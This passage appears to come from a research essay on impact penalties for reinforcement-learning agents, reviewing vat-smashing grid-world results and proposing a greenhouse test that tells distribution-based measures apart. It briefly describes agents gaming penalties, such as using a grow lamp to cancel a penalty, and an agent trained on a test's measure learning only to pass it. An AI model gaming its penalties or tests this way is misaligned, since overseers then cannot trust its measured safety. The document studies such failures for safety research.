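No published experiment appears to have tested an impact penalty that compares whole outcome distributions, in either deterministic or stochastic environments. The penalties tested recently still compare single numbers.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines an AUP-style penalty based on random rewards with a reward for helping others. Its grid worlds are based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In the simplest world, an empty vat blocks the agent's way to its goal. Adding the penalty raised the share of vats that survived from 4% to more than 99%.

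The penalty worked less well when someone was trapped in the vat. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to clear its path, which rescued the person 99% of the time. With the penalty alone, the agent left the vat intact and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding the reward for helping others raised the rate to more than 99%. A penalty can therefore prevent good side effects as well as bad ones. But these worlds don't test gambles, because smashing a vat has a fixed result and the trapped person doesn't move.

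Overman and Bayati tested their AUP-inspired method on code editing and text-based games, and violation rates closely matched the targets they had set. Even when the rate is on target, a few violations can be very serious if the loss for each one doesn't reflect its severity.

The closest experiments use whole distributions, but they don't measure how an agent changes its surroundings compared with doing nothing. When training a language model, Chittepu and colleagues compared the distribution of its harmfulness scores with a reference model's. Lazzati and Metelli used imitation learning to match an expert's distribution of returns. Both experiments show that an agent can learn from such comparisons.

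### An environment that would tell the measures apart

A test of distribution-based penalties needs actions whose averages match the baseline but whose distributions don't. The greenhouse can serve as such a test. Each time, the designer offers the robot a choice between a harmless detour and a short cut that involves one of the options. The short cut is worth 1. The detour starts out worth almost as much, and the designer lowers its value until the robot switches to the short cut.

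Each measure predicts a different set of switching points. With the scale of 50 and λ = 0.67, the robot should switch when the value of the detour falls below these numbers:

| | A | B | C | D | Controller that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean alone (AUP) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mean and variance | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mean and CVaR at 5% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
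| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Largest fall in CVaR at any level | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No two rows are the same, so the switching points show which measure the robot's behaviour follows. They also show how strongly a penalty protects the seedlings, which a pass-or-fail test would not. For example, Wasserstein distance deters the robot from option B only if the detour is worth at least 0.92.

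The designer should run the test in two stages, first giving the robot the exact probabilities and then making it learn them from experience. If the robot chooses a dangerous option even with the exact probabilities, the problem is the measure or its weight. If it does so only in the second stage, the problem is estimation. Because the designer has set the probabilities, they can score the robot by recording which option it chose, without waiting for rare disasters.

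Several variations would test weaknesses that the five options don't cover:

- **When the gamble is settled.** In one version, the seedlings' fate is decided as soon as the robot turns the valve, and in another at the end of the week. A penalty on the state the robot has reached may detect the first gamble and miss the second.
- **Harmless randomness.** The robot can fix the weather's effect on the seedlings at no cost and with no benefit to its task. A robot that does so has the same incentive as the agent that destroyed the spawners.
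- **Compensation.** The robot can pick up a grow lamp on its way past the heating pipe. If it does so only when the penalty is on, it is using the lamp to cancel the penalty.
- **Joint failure.** A short cut connects two greenhouses to one heater, without changing the chance that either one fails.

To test how well an optimizer can search for gaps, the designer can replace the single valve with a panel of 1,000 valves. Each valve leads to a different distribution of survivors, and the riskier ones get the crate across slightly faster. The designer then compares the risk of the valve the robot chooses with the limit from the linear programme at the same tolerance. If the chosen risk approaches that limit as the designer adds valves, the linear programme is a realistic guide to what the agent will do. If the risk stays far below the limit, the agent's narrow choice of actions provides some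 of the protection, and a more capable agent might not be so restricted.

The score must stay separate from the penalty. *SafeLife 1.0* requires this because an agent trained on the test's own measure would only learn to pass the test. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) follows the same principle in a grid world with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The assistant's training objective never includes the bystander. After training, the researchers simulate many short runs to estimate how much control over the future the bystander has lost. In the greenhouse, the hidden score could come from customers the designer never mentions to the robot, such as one who needs forty seedlings and one who can buy from either greenhouse. The designer should choose λ on one set of levels and report results on another.

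The simulator can also run each week twice with the same random events, once with the robot's action and once without. This shows how often the action leaves a customer worse off, which neither an average nor a pair of distributions can show. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the concern that training on expected outcomes can leave some individuals worse off than under the status quo.

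Finally, the test needs a comparison agent with no penalty. If that agent already avoids the dangerous short cuts, as it nearly always did in the conveyor-belt world, a good score with the penalty doesn't show that the penalty prevents harm. The designer should also include an agent that always does nothing. Its penalty should be zero apart from sampling error, whatever the weather.
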